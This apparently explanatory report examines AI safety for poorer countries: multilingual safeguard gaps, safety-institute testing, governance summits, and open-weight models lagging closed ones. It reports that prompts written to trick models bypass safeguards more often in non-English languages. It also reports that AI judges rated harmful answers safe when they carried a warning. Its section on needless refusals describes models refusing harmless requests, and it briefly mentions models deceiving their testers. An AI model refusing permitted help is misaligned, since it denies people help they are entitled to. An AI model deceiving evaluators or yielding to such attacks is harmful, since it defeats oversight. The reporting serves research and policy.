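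Many people mix languages within a sentence, for example by starting a question in Hindi and finishing it in English. Aindriya, a developer who built the tool ShhorAI in 2018 and 2019, told the Indian outlet BehanBox that the existing datasets were "really bad" and lacked mixed speech such as Hinglish. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026), a February paper that brings together four earlier studies, reports that safeguards also weaken on mixed-language messages written by ordinary users. In these messages, the model gives less weight to the words that signal harm and more to the harmless words around them.

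Some harms depend on context rather than on any particular word. A classifier may rate a joke about a surname as harmless, even though the joke is cruel in a place where surnames reveal caste. Banerjee and colleagues describe a test across 11 cultures, on subjects such as religion, migration and corruption. Small and medium-sized models passed the standard checks for toxic language, but local reviewers judged some of their answers insensitive or harmful.

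Corrections made to a model in one language don't always work in others either. When researchers corrected facts inside a model in English, the corrections often failed in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A fix may therefore help only people who write to the model in English.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful answer through or by refusing a harmless request. The second error can also do harm, for example when a nurse asks in Khmer about the safe dose of a painkiller and is refused help she needs.

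Both errors can occur because a classifier can't reliably tell harmful messages from harmless ones. Suppose it scores messages from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 50. In English, it gives most harmful messages about 90 and most harmless ones about 10. In a language it handles poorly, it gives both kinds scores between 40 and 60, so it misses some harmful messages and blocks some harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off would catch more harmful messages but also block more harmless ones, so reducing both errors requires a better classifier.

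In this illustrative example, 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A filter catches 90 per cent of harmful requests in English but only 60 per cent in another language. It wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests in English and 6 per cent in the other language.

| Error | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, out of 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 980 | 10 | 59 |

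Needless refusals are far more common in this example because most people ask for harmless things. A test that contains only harmful prompts would miss these refusals and would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything in Khmer.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers 12 South Asian languages that more than 1.2 billion people speak. Some models refused harmless prompts in less common scripts or were too quick to flag political subjects, while others missed unsafe content. Safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. That is a bad result, but it may sound worse than it is. If all 12 verdicts had to match to count as agreement, and each language independently gave the usual verdict 84 per cent of the time, agreement would be about 0.84¹², or 12 per cent.

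### What the safety institutes found

Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint test with Britain's AI Security Institute and official bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. Kenya was the only participant from the Global South. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but label them Model A and Model B without saying which is which.

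The institutes started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick the model. They translated these, in some cases only partly, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Some prompts were harmless. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

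On average, 85.1 per cent of Model A's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 per cent of Model B's. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, though always within about 10 to 15 per cent. This gap affected Mandarin and Japanese as well as Kiswahili, so it doesn't follow national wealth closely. The choice of model mattered about as much as the language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category, so a school in Mombasa might gain more from switching models than from switching to English.

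English was not always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptability rate was about 8 per cent lower than the best-scoring language's for Model A and about 14 per cent lower for Model B. Canada's testers found Cantonese about as safe as English in the categories they covered.

The overall gap probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. More than a third of the original prompts were written to trick the model, and safeguards were weakest against these, especially outside English. Some answers may also have failed because they made no sense. When asked in Telugu about a person's family, one model switched to English and made up a film career. The institutes ran each test only once, apart from some preliminary checks, and few people reviewed each language.

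They also compared the human judgments with those of another AI model, a cheap substitute that many researchers use. The two disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu. Usually, the answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the AI judge rated it safe because of the warning. A developer who relies on automated judges could easily overestimate a product's safety in Telugu.

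### A smaller test, and whether the gap has narrowed

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 75 prompts in each of six languages. The researchers used machine translation for the non-English prompts and a classifier to label each response safe or unsafe. The test is small enough to repeat on a laptop.

| Language | Unsafe responses | Rate |
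|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 of 75 | 6.7% |
| Swahili | 8 of 75 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 8 of 75 | 10.7% |
| Two other languages combined | 14 of 150 | 9.3% |

In the five languages other than English, 35 of 375 responses were unsafe, compared with none of 75 in English. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 770 tries. But the sample is too small to show that Tagalog is safer than Swahili, and the true English rate could be as high as about 4 per cent. The automated labels are a bigger concern, because the institutes' AI judge often disagreed with people and nobody checked these labels with native speakers or a stronger classifier.

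The gap was already well known in 2023 and 2024. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study from that period in which models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user wasn't trying to cause harm. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) describes another early test, XSafety, which covered 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages. All four models tested gave significantly more unsafe responses in other languages than in English.

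Since then, developers have done more safety training in other languages, and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* presents the gap it found as what remains after that training. Commercial models seem to have improved more. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 61 configurations from five families of closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, in ten languages. It found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Configurations from the same family probably resemble each other, so the 61 results are not independent evidence. Still, English is no longer always the safest language for commercial models.

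The gap has probably narrowed in the main commercial products, though responses in low-resource languages were still less consistent. There is much less reason for confidence about Twi or Amharic, or about small models that a clinic might run on its own computer. None of these tests included Fable 5.2, and a model may do badly in a language that its predecessor handled well.

Better language skills could also make weak safeguards more dangerous. If a model has weak safeguards in Telugu, becoming fluent could make it more useful to a Telugu speaker who wants to hurt somebody. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including frontier AI developers, set a five-year goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own language and voice, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). If the signatories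 improve fluency before safeguards, some users could be at greater risk for a while.

Cost may slow the work on safeguards. *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, from the UN Development Programme, says that AI systems can cost up to five times as much to use in other languages as in English. One reason is that models often split words in less common languages into more tokens. At five times the cost, the 3.5-cent question to Fable 5.1 would cost 17.5 cents, and a classifier checking the text would also have more tokens to process. The number of languages is another obstacle for AI companies. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that industry representatives at the network's launch acknowledged how hard it was to extend local testing to thousands of languages and millions of cultural settings.

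A company can improve its safeguards a few languages at a time, and a reasonable minimum would be to start with those in which it already has millions of customers. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that made several open models safer in ten languages by adjusting only about 3 per cent of each model's parameters.

### African languages and Caribbean creoles

In November 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN-backed group whose July report described the gap in computing power, published a brief on countries' AI capacity. Models "still perform far worse and can be less safe" in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, allAfrica reported. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the United Nations Innovation Network, makes the narrower safety claim that people can bypass protections more easily in some low-resource languages.

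The brief's broader concern about performance also matters for safety. A safeguard that stops a model from helping with a crime doesn't stop it from making honest mistakes. In Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous pesticides", according to Jordan News. A filter would probably not block either translation, because a question about a drip is harmless. A foreign doctor relying on the translation might miss a mistake that a Tigrinya-speaking nurse would notice immediately.

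According to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026), the panel recommends building test sets with native speakers and wants governments to test systems in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. Testing in dialects matters because a model that handles one variety of Arabic may misunderstand someone who speaks another. Published tests can only partly replace this local testing. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu) reviewed 37 sets of test questions, 27 of them about safety, and found that such tests often miss variation within a language and harms specific to a culture.

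### The X-ray that looked normal

Medical AI can have a similar problem even when language isn't involved. According to the newsletter Under Development, a tuberculosis detection model that developers had validated elsewhere flagged only about 25 per cent of the abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. Without another check, the people it missed could have gone home believing they were well.

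That figure also depends on the cut-off score, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the software could not read South African patients' lung X-rays. *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* describes a screening programme in rural KwaZulu-Natal that enrolled 9,914 people. Software scored each X-ray from 0 to 100, and people above the cut-off went on to a sputum test. The usual cut-off was 25, but for several months in 2018 the programme used 60. Someone with no symptoms and a score of 40 would have been sent for a test at the lower cut-off but not at the higher one. A cut-off that suits one hospital could miss most of the abnormal images at another, even if the software is good at ranking patients by risk. Lowering the cut-off adds no software cost, but the clinic then has to pay for more sputum tests on healthy people.

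Sometimes software ranks patients poorly, and changing the cut-off cannot fix that. *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray* (Palmer, Seddon and colleagues, 2023) tested software made for adults on South African children. The researchers measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The software's AUC was 0.58, and rose to 0.72 after the researchers retrained it on local children's X-rays. The problem was the patients' age rather than their country, so the software might have done as poorly on children in Boston.

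Other software has done much better in South Africa. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 commercial products on X-rays from a South African survey. Five of them had an AUC above 0.86 in a population with high rates of tuberculosis and HIV, according to Hall (2024). A health ministry that ran a local test could choose one of those five rather than risk buying a worse product based on results from another country.

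### Where protection depends on the law

The right answer to a request can also depend on the user's country. One prompt in the institutes' joint test concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's testers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016, 50 years after the end of the year he died, so the request was no longer a test of misuse. In Britain, copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so the poem is still protected. A model that gave the same answer in both countries would be too strict in Canada or too lenient in Britain.

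For more serious harms, a company may protect people only where the law requires it. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Business Today (2026) reported widespread criticism and calls for investigation. xAI's social network, X, then announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the site from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and that this limit applied to all users. It also blocked Grok on X from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images were illegal.

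The second limit depends on the location of the person making the image. If a woman's country bans these images, the block doesn't stop a man in a country without such a law from making one of her. A man in her own city could also avoid the block by using a virtual private network to appear to be abroad. People whose own country has no such law have the least protection, since even their neighbours can make the images freely.

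It is reasonable for some limits to vary by country. Some governments ban insults to a king or criticism of a religion, and a company that applied every country's bans worldwide would let the strictest governments censor everyone. That argument is much weaker for sexual images of real people who haven't agreed to them, because the harm to the victim doesn't depend on her country's laws. X's worldwide limit on editing shows that a company can choose to go further than local law requires.

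Even rich countries have gaps in their rules. According to Boechat, 83 per cent of OECD members, most of which are rich, have a body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before using it. Their citizens therefore can't count on anyone having tested a government chatbot either.

A small country may find it harder to make a foreign company obey the rules it does pass. At the Bridgetown summit, Mia Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also said her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this had to be "a condition of the sale", as allAfrica reported. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company that disliked the condition could leave without losing much money. If the EU made the same demand, a company that left would lose far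 more customers.

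## What safety help do poorer countries receive?

A small country that can't make a foreign developer obey its rules depends on the help that other governments, international bodies and companies choose to offer. Critics say this help is almost all guidance. The table groups the main offers as of December 2026.

| Kind of help | What exists | What a government can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | UNESCO's readiness assessments, guides for policymakers, published advice on testing models | Find gaps in its laws and skills, and draft better rules |
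| Training | A UN-supported network of national centres, at an early stage | Send officials and researchers to learn |
| Testing capacity | The international network of AI safety institutes, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a network of health regulators | Join tests and share results, if it is a member |
| Enforceable rights | None in these programmes | Nothing |

Advice is the cheapest help to provide because one guide can serve many ministries. T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks that advised the G20 governments in 2024, cites a primer on responsible and safe AI written for policymakers in the Global South. Such a document could save months for an official drafting a country's first AI rules. But nobody is obliged to act on a primer or a UNESCO assessment.

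Training is less developed. In July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network that would share knowledge and widen access to training. He also said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

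Governments did ask for help with capacity-building. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before its July meeting on AI, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, likewise calls AI "first and foremost a development issue". So training can be what these governments wanted rather than a poor substitute for it. But "capacity" can mean a computing centre or a two-day workshop, and donors will find the workshop much easier to pay for.

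The health regulators' network offers more practical help. In September 2025 India agreed to work with HealthAI, whose network already included Britain and Singapore. Members share safety protocols and monitor how AI performs in clinics, according to India's Press Information Bureau (2025). If the British regulator noticed that a scan-reading tool was missing tumours, its Indian counterpart could check the same tool before more hospitals bought it. However, the announcement describes plans and gives no example of a hospital changing or dropping a tool.

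### How an institute gets to test a model

A government's AI safety institute can buy access to a publicly sold model like any other customer and test it, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

The developer first gives the institute's staff access to the unreleased model. The staff decide what they need to know, such as whether the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and choose tasks that would reveal it. They then try to get the model's best performance (called capability elicitation), because a poorly written prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless. Finally, they report their findings, and the developer decides whether to fix any problems, delay the release or go ahead anyway.

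*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. When the developer fixes one before launch, users in Kampala benefit along with users in London. This protects countries that have no such institute, but those countries have no influence over what the testers look for.

The British institute relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them hand over a model. It therefore lost its early access in September 2026, when the White House asked for American reviews to come first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the administration dropped its request in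 October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. American companies may now share their models with Britain, but they don't have to.

Britain and the United States have the best-documented arrangements for early testing. The EU negotiated for access to particular models during 2026. France, Japan and several other countries also have institutes, but setting one up doesn't guarantee an agreement with a developer. The UN's scientific panel found that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*. Without that expertise, a government couldn't do much with early access even if a developer offered it.

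### What Kenya and India can do

The international network of institutes dates from November 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members in July 2026 as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only one from the Global South. India is not a member, although the network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February. In October, the Hindustan Times was still calling for an Indian institute in its headline, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

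The network also dropped "safety" from its name after talks in San Diego in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that the American member promised to keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the network. The other members presumably promote their own interests too, so Kenya's representative is the only one of the ten whose job is to promote Kenya's.

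Members get shared methods and a chance to take part in joint tests. In July the network finished its first guidance document, which covers how to choose tests, compare results and record what happened. It is meant for outside evaluators as well as members, so a university in Dhaka could use it. The French institute added a paper on testing with little money, which advises evaluators to first identify which decision a test could change, and to run light tests before paying for deeper ones. The Canadian institute recommends openness but would withhold sensitive details, such as the questions in a test of hacking skill. That is sensible, but it means people outside the network cannot repeat some of the most important tests.

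Kenya has already used its membership to take part in the joint language test that Singapore led. The testers didn't need a company's permission because both models were open-weight. Testing a commercial model after its release needn't cost much. The joint test used roughly 7,000 prompts, and running them all on Fable 5.1 would cost about $245, at 3.5 cents for a short question. Prompts in some languages would cost more, and paying people to judge the answers would cost more than running the prompts. The company might also suspend an account that sent thousands of harmful requests.

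Early access would give Kenya more time to find a model's flaws before the public uses it. If Kenya finds after release that a model gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili, people may have been following that advice for weeks. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) describes Kenya's membership and its communications regulator's sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI products, as encouraging first steps. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. She mentions no agreement that would let Kenya see a model before its release.

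### A network without a government behind it

Many countries are unlikely to have their own institute soon. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, gave this as a reason for launching the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi in February 2026. The network's other founders include a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. The founders are research and civil society organisations, which often see a product in use long before a government laboratory would consider testing it.

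The network announced five projects for its first year, according to Digital Watch:

- multilingual benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test questions;
- a classification of AI harms related to gender, to improve incident reports;
- guidelines for governments buying AI;
- better evaluation methods, beginning with effects on jobs;
- tests of whether AI health tools help doctors.

An example from the launch shows why local testers matter. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that the words for "waters have broken", a sign that labour has started, may translate literally as "thrown away water". A system that relied on the literal translation could miss an emergency. A midwife who spoke the language would know to include the phrase in the test.

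The buying guidelines may be the most useful of the five, because they could give companies a reason to act on test results. A health ministry could refuse to pay for a chatbot until it passed a test in the patients' language, and could require the company by contract to fix errors. Without this kind of pressure, the network can only publish a bad result and hope that the company responds. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

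Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out that the network was one of several for AI safety starting at the same time, including others in Africa and China, and asked them to coordinate. If five groups each wrote their own Swahili test, they would waste the time of staff they cannot easily replace.

### Who writes the rules?

Most of the advice comes from places that already have strong AI industries. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, and New America, an American one, reviewed more than 470 sets of AI principles, policies and standards that governments, companies and civil society groups issued from 2011 to 2023. Europe, the United States and China produced 63 per cent of them, according to The Global Observatory's *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI* (2024). The rest of Asia produced 19 per cent, and Latin America and the Caribbean produced 5 per cent. Africa, which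 has nearly a fifth of the world's people, produced 2 per cent, or about nine documents.

Counting documents is a crude way to measure influence, because one company's page of principles counts as much as a government's binding rules. The review is also three years out of date. But the Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps*, a June 2025 mapping, still found the United States, Europe and China leading in AI regulation and most other countries struggling to keep up.

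Who writes a rule matters because a rule that suits one country can hurt another. T20 Brasil describes a draft Kenyan law that would have made companies buy a costly government licence before releasing an AI model, an idea popular with American lawmakers and large American developers. The fee would have been a minor expense for a company the size of Google, but not for Kenyan start-ups, which objected strongly. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, argues that rich countries worry mainly about misuse of AI, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", meaning the crops, lessons and diagnoses they lose by adopting AI too slowly.

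### From Bletchley to Geneva

More countries now take part in international talks on AI than in 2023, when Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty nations agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government. Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. By the time France hosted another in Paris in February 2025, the emphasis had moved away from safety. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes the Paris summit as celebrating large investments and treating regulation as a possible barrier to progress. An African summit in Kigali later that year also gave more attention to development than to large-scale risks.

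In February 2026 New Delhi became the first city in the Global South to host a summit in the series that began at Bletchley. By then, more than 100 countries were taking part in these discussions, a UN official said at the launch of the Global South network. Safety was one of seven themes, alongside others such as science, skills and economic growth, according to Research ICT Africa's *RIA at the India AI Impact Summit*. Safety therefore took up less of the agenda as more countries joined, perhaps because the newcomers wanted to discuss other subjects.

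At the AI summit in New Delhi, major AI companies made two promises that could help poorer countries. They said they would share data on how people use their models and develop tests of how well the models perform in different languages. A Bangladeshi hospital could use the test results to choose a chatbot for Bengali-speaking patients. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that published nothing would risk embarrassment but no penalty.

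The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres said that "for the first time, every country has a seat at the table". CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, so around 30 of the UN's 193 members seem not to have sent one. Participation was still a big change from earlier initiatives. A few weeks before, Morocco's UN ambassador had quoted UN trade and development figures showing that only seven countries, all developed, took part in every major AI governance initiative and 118 took part in none, according to iAfrica's *Morocco’s UN envoy calls for inclusive global AI governance*. If those figures covered the UN's members and were still current, at most 75 members had taken part in any such initiative, and at least 88 of the Geneva delegations would have come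 from countries that had taken part in none.

Several of these countries used their attendance to object. In the safety session, a Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that when infrastructure is concentrated, so is the evidence about AI's risks. Orembo reports that the session was about making national rules compatible, which left little room to discuss what should count as a safety problem.

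In their closing summary, the meeting's two chairs saw broad agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The summary doesn't oblige developers to test in languages such as Hausa, or rich countries to pay for such tests. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. In the meantime, participants at the Bridgetown summit in November called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks in the Global South, Xinhua reported.

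### Do the institutes look for the wrong harms?

Orembo distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving its testers or helping with a cyberattack, and the institutes concentrate on these. Deployment risks come from how an organisation uses a system and whether anyone can correct its mistakes. Her examples include a credit score that shuts out informal workers and an automated welfare system with no way to appeal. Either could use a model that had passed every frontier safety test.

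She also argues that safety rules often assume that a country has working institutions. For example, a company might publish a report admitting that its welfare software wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty. In a country with an active press and a strong regulator, the report could lead to a lawsuit and a fix. In a country with neither, the software may go on wrongly rejecting applicants even though the company has met its duty to publish.

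I find this argument stronger for some of Orembo's examples than for others.

A credit score may not involve a frontier model, in which case better frontier model testing in London or San Francisco wouldn't reveal a problem with it. The lender and the financial regulator in Nairobi would have to fix the problem, and the most useful outside help might be money for the regulator. For medical translation, by contrast, the developer could test the languages before release but often doesn't.

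Poorer countries face frontier risks too, as the AI-assisted break-in at Thailand's finance ministry showed. Wiaterek and colleagues argued in 2025 that spending on safety helps a country develop rather than delaying the benefits of AI. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost about 2.4 per cent of the country's annual output. A few years of ordinary security work would probably have cost far less.

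Their other evidence is mixed. They credit the success of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, partly to security that reassured its users, but the service was also cheap and convenient, so it is unclear how much the security contributed. They also write that cybercrime cost African nations 10 per cent of their output in 2021, or $4.12 billion. Those two numbers can't both be right, because Africa's output was well over $2 trillion, and $4.12 billion is less than 0.2 per cent of that.

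Wiaterek and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that figure. It is also more compatible with Orembo's than it first seems, because they warn that generic global frameworks often miss local dangers. Both arguments would support hiring a tester to check a maternity chatbot in its patients' language. They would conflict more if a government had to choose between that tester and a specialist in AI-assisted hacking. Orembo suggests a regional institute under the African Union, which could perhaps afford both.

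### How accurate is "only guidance"?

Kenya gets more than guidance. It has taken part in official tests and belongs to the group that writes the testing methods. India has its health agreement, and its cyberattack response team reportedly joined the Mythos programme in June. Malawi has neither a place in the institute network nor any known Mythos user, so the phrase describes its position much better.

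Even in Malawi, people receive protection that isn't counted as aid, such as browser security fixes and any fixes that developers make to their models after British testing. These fixes probably reduce risk more than most workshops do. But developers make them for other customers, so they are least likely to cover software or languages that only Malawians use.

The help that governments and international bodies deliberately offer is therefore mostly guidance, but calling it "only guidance" is an exaggeration. The critics' strongest point is that poorer countries lack rights. Britain's 17 days without early access show that a rich ally can lack them too, but Britain has an institute that companies want to work with. A Malawian clinic that finds a chatbot giving dangerous advice in Chichewa can report the fault to the developer, but the developer doesn't have to reply unless the clinic's contract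 or Malawian law requires it.

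## Can openly available models close the gap?

The clinic in Malawi has to wait for the developer because only the developer can change the model. If the clinic's chatbot ran on an open-weight model, a programmer in Lilongwe could correct the Chichewa answers without asking anyone. Open models are usually free to download and, on many tests, only months behind the best closed ones. If that is good enough, most countries don't need frontier models, and the complaint about access is much weaker.

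### What downloading allows

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the practical advantages of open-weight models. Users can host the model privately, so no data goes back to the developer. They can adapt it to a particular task, and the developer can't alter or retire their copy. A hospital with a downloaded model could have worked normally through the 19 days in June when Fable 5 was unavailable.

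Open models are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both models solved every time.

However, few hospitals could run the best open models on their own computers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A hospital would have to run a much smaller model or rent the large one from a hosting company. If it rented, it would depend on the host, but it could switch hosts and keep the same model because several companies can offer the same weights.

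### Three routes and "small AI"

Just before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief describing three ways countries can build AI capacity. They can use existing AI systems, run or adapt open models, or build new ones, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Using existing systems is quick but usually leaves the supplier in control. Building new models gives a country the most control but costs the most, and the Tony Blair Institute thinks it is often an inefficient use of a middle power's money. Ukraine chose to adapt an open model, with Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for its national language model.

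The panel wants countries to start from the problem they are trying to solve. According to UNIN, it considers the effect of frontier models on whole economies uncertain, but narrower systems have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

In October the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* made a similar case for "small AI", meaning cheaper tools built for one task. It argues that such tools can already help farmers, teachers and health workers where bandwidth and computing power are limited. The Bank now sees the main bottlenecks as infrastructure, data, skills and management rather than the technology itself. About 23 per cent of formal firms in India report using some AI, compared with 43 per cent in the United States, and the gap is wider for advanced uses.

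These are good arguments against spending a health budget on building a frontier model, but the critics mostly complain that they can't use one and are exposed to people who can. An AI crop adviser that runs on a cheap phone doesn't help Ghana's grid operator find flaws in its software. The panel says countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by choosing narrower systems or adapting open ones. That may help them avoid risks from their own systems, but it doesn't stop other people from attacking them with different ones.

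### The budget for a small adaptation

The panel also says that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing and local data. Suppose a maternity hospital in Mombasa wants a small open model to answer patients' questions in Kiswahili. Nurses write 10,000 questions with good answers. A program then fine-tunes the model on these pairs, adjusting some of its weights so that its answers become more like the nurses'. Midwives judge its answers to 1,000 new questions and compare them with the original model's answers.

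| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions and answers | 1,000 hours at $8 | $8,000 |
| Rented computing | 60 hours | $1,000 |
| Testing before and after | 100 hours at $8 | $800 |
| Total | | $9,800 |

According to an essay on African AI safety research published by Brookings, an American think tank, $1,000 a month buys about two hours of computing a day on an older Nvidia A100 chip. That is about $17 an hour, which looks high for one chip, so the actual cost could be lower.

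More than 80 per cent of the money goes on the nurses' data, which the hospital can reuse, so adapting a better open model when one comes out would cost only $1,800. The panel says that data in general has the highest reuse value but attracts the least investment.

Even a large improvement, from 70 to 85 per cent acceptable answers, would leave 150 of the 1,000 answers unacceptable, too many for a service with no nurse checking it. Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. The hospital should therefore test in Kiswahili whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, which would add to the cost.

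### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag. For a given score *s*:

lag(*s*) = date an open model first reaches *s* − date a closed model first reached *s*

If a closed model first scores 60 per cent in January and an open model first does so in May, the lag at that score is four months. The table draws on AISI's study, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

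| Published | Ability | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Barry |

The newest result, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), compared the two models on three simulated computer networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and by then Anthropic had stronger models. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the abilities available to everyone had grown.

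An open model now rivals the restricted Mythos models of spring and early summer at hacking, and any organisation can download it without passing a background check. This is the best evidence that restricted release delays access rather than denying it. But a country relying on open models would be about as far behind Anthropic's next model as open models were behind Mythos.

The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, or train on the questions by accident. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fits this pattern. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. That test, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a program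 in another programming language. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported bugs (public test) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs (private test) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

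A software company would notice the difference between the models on a large code rewrite, but a student in Dhaka would hardly notice it on school mathematics. However, the mathematics test couldn't show a difference, because all three models score so close to 100.

### When a few months matter

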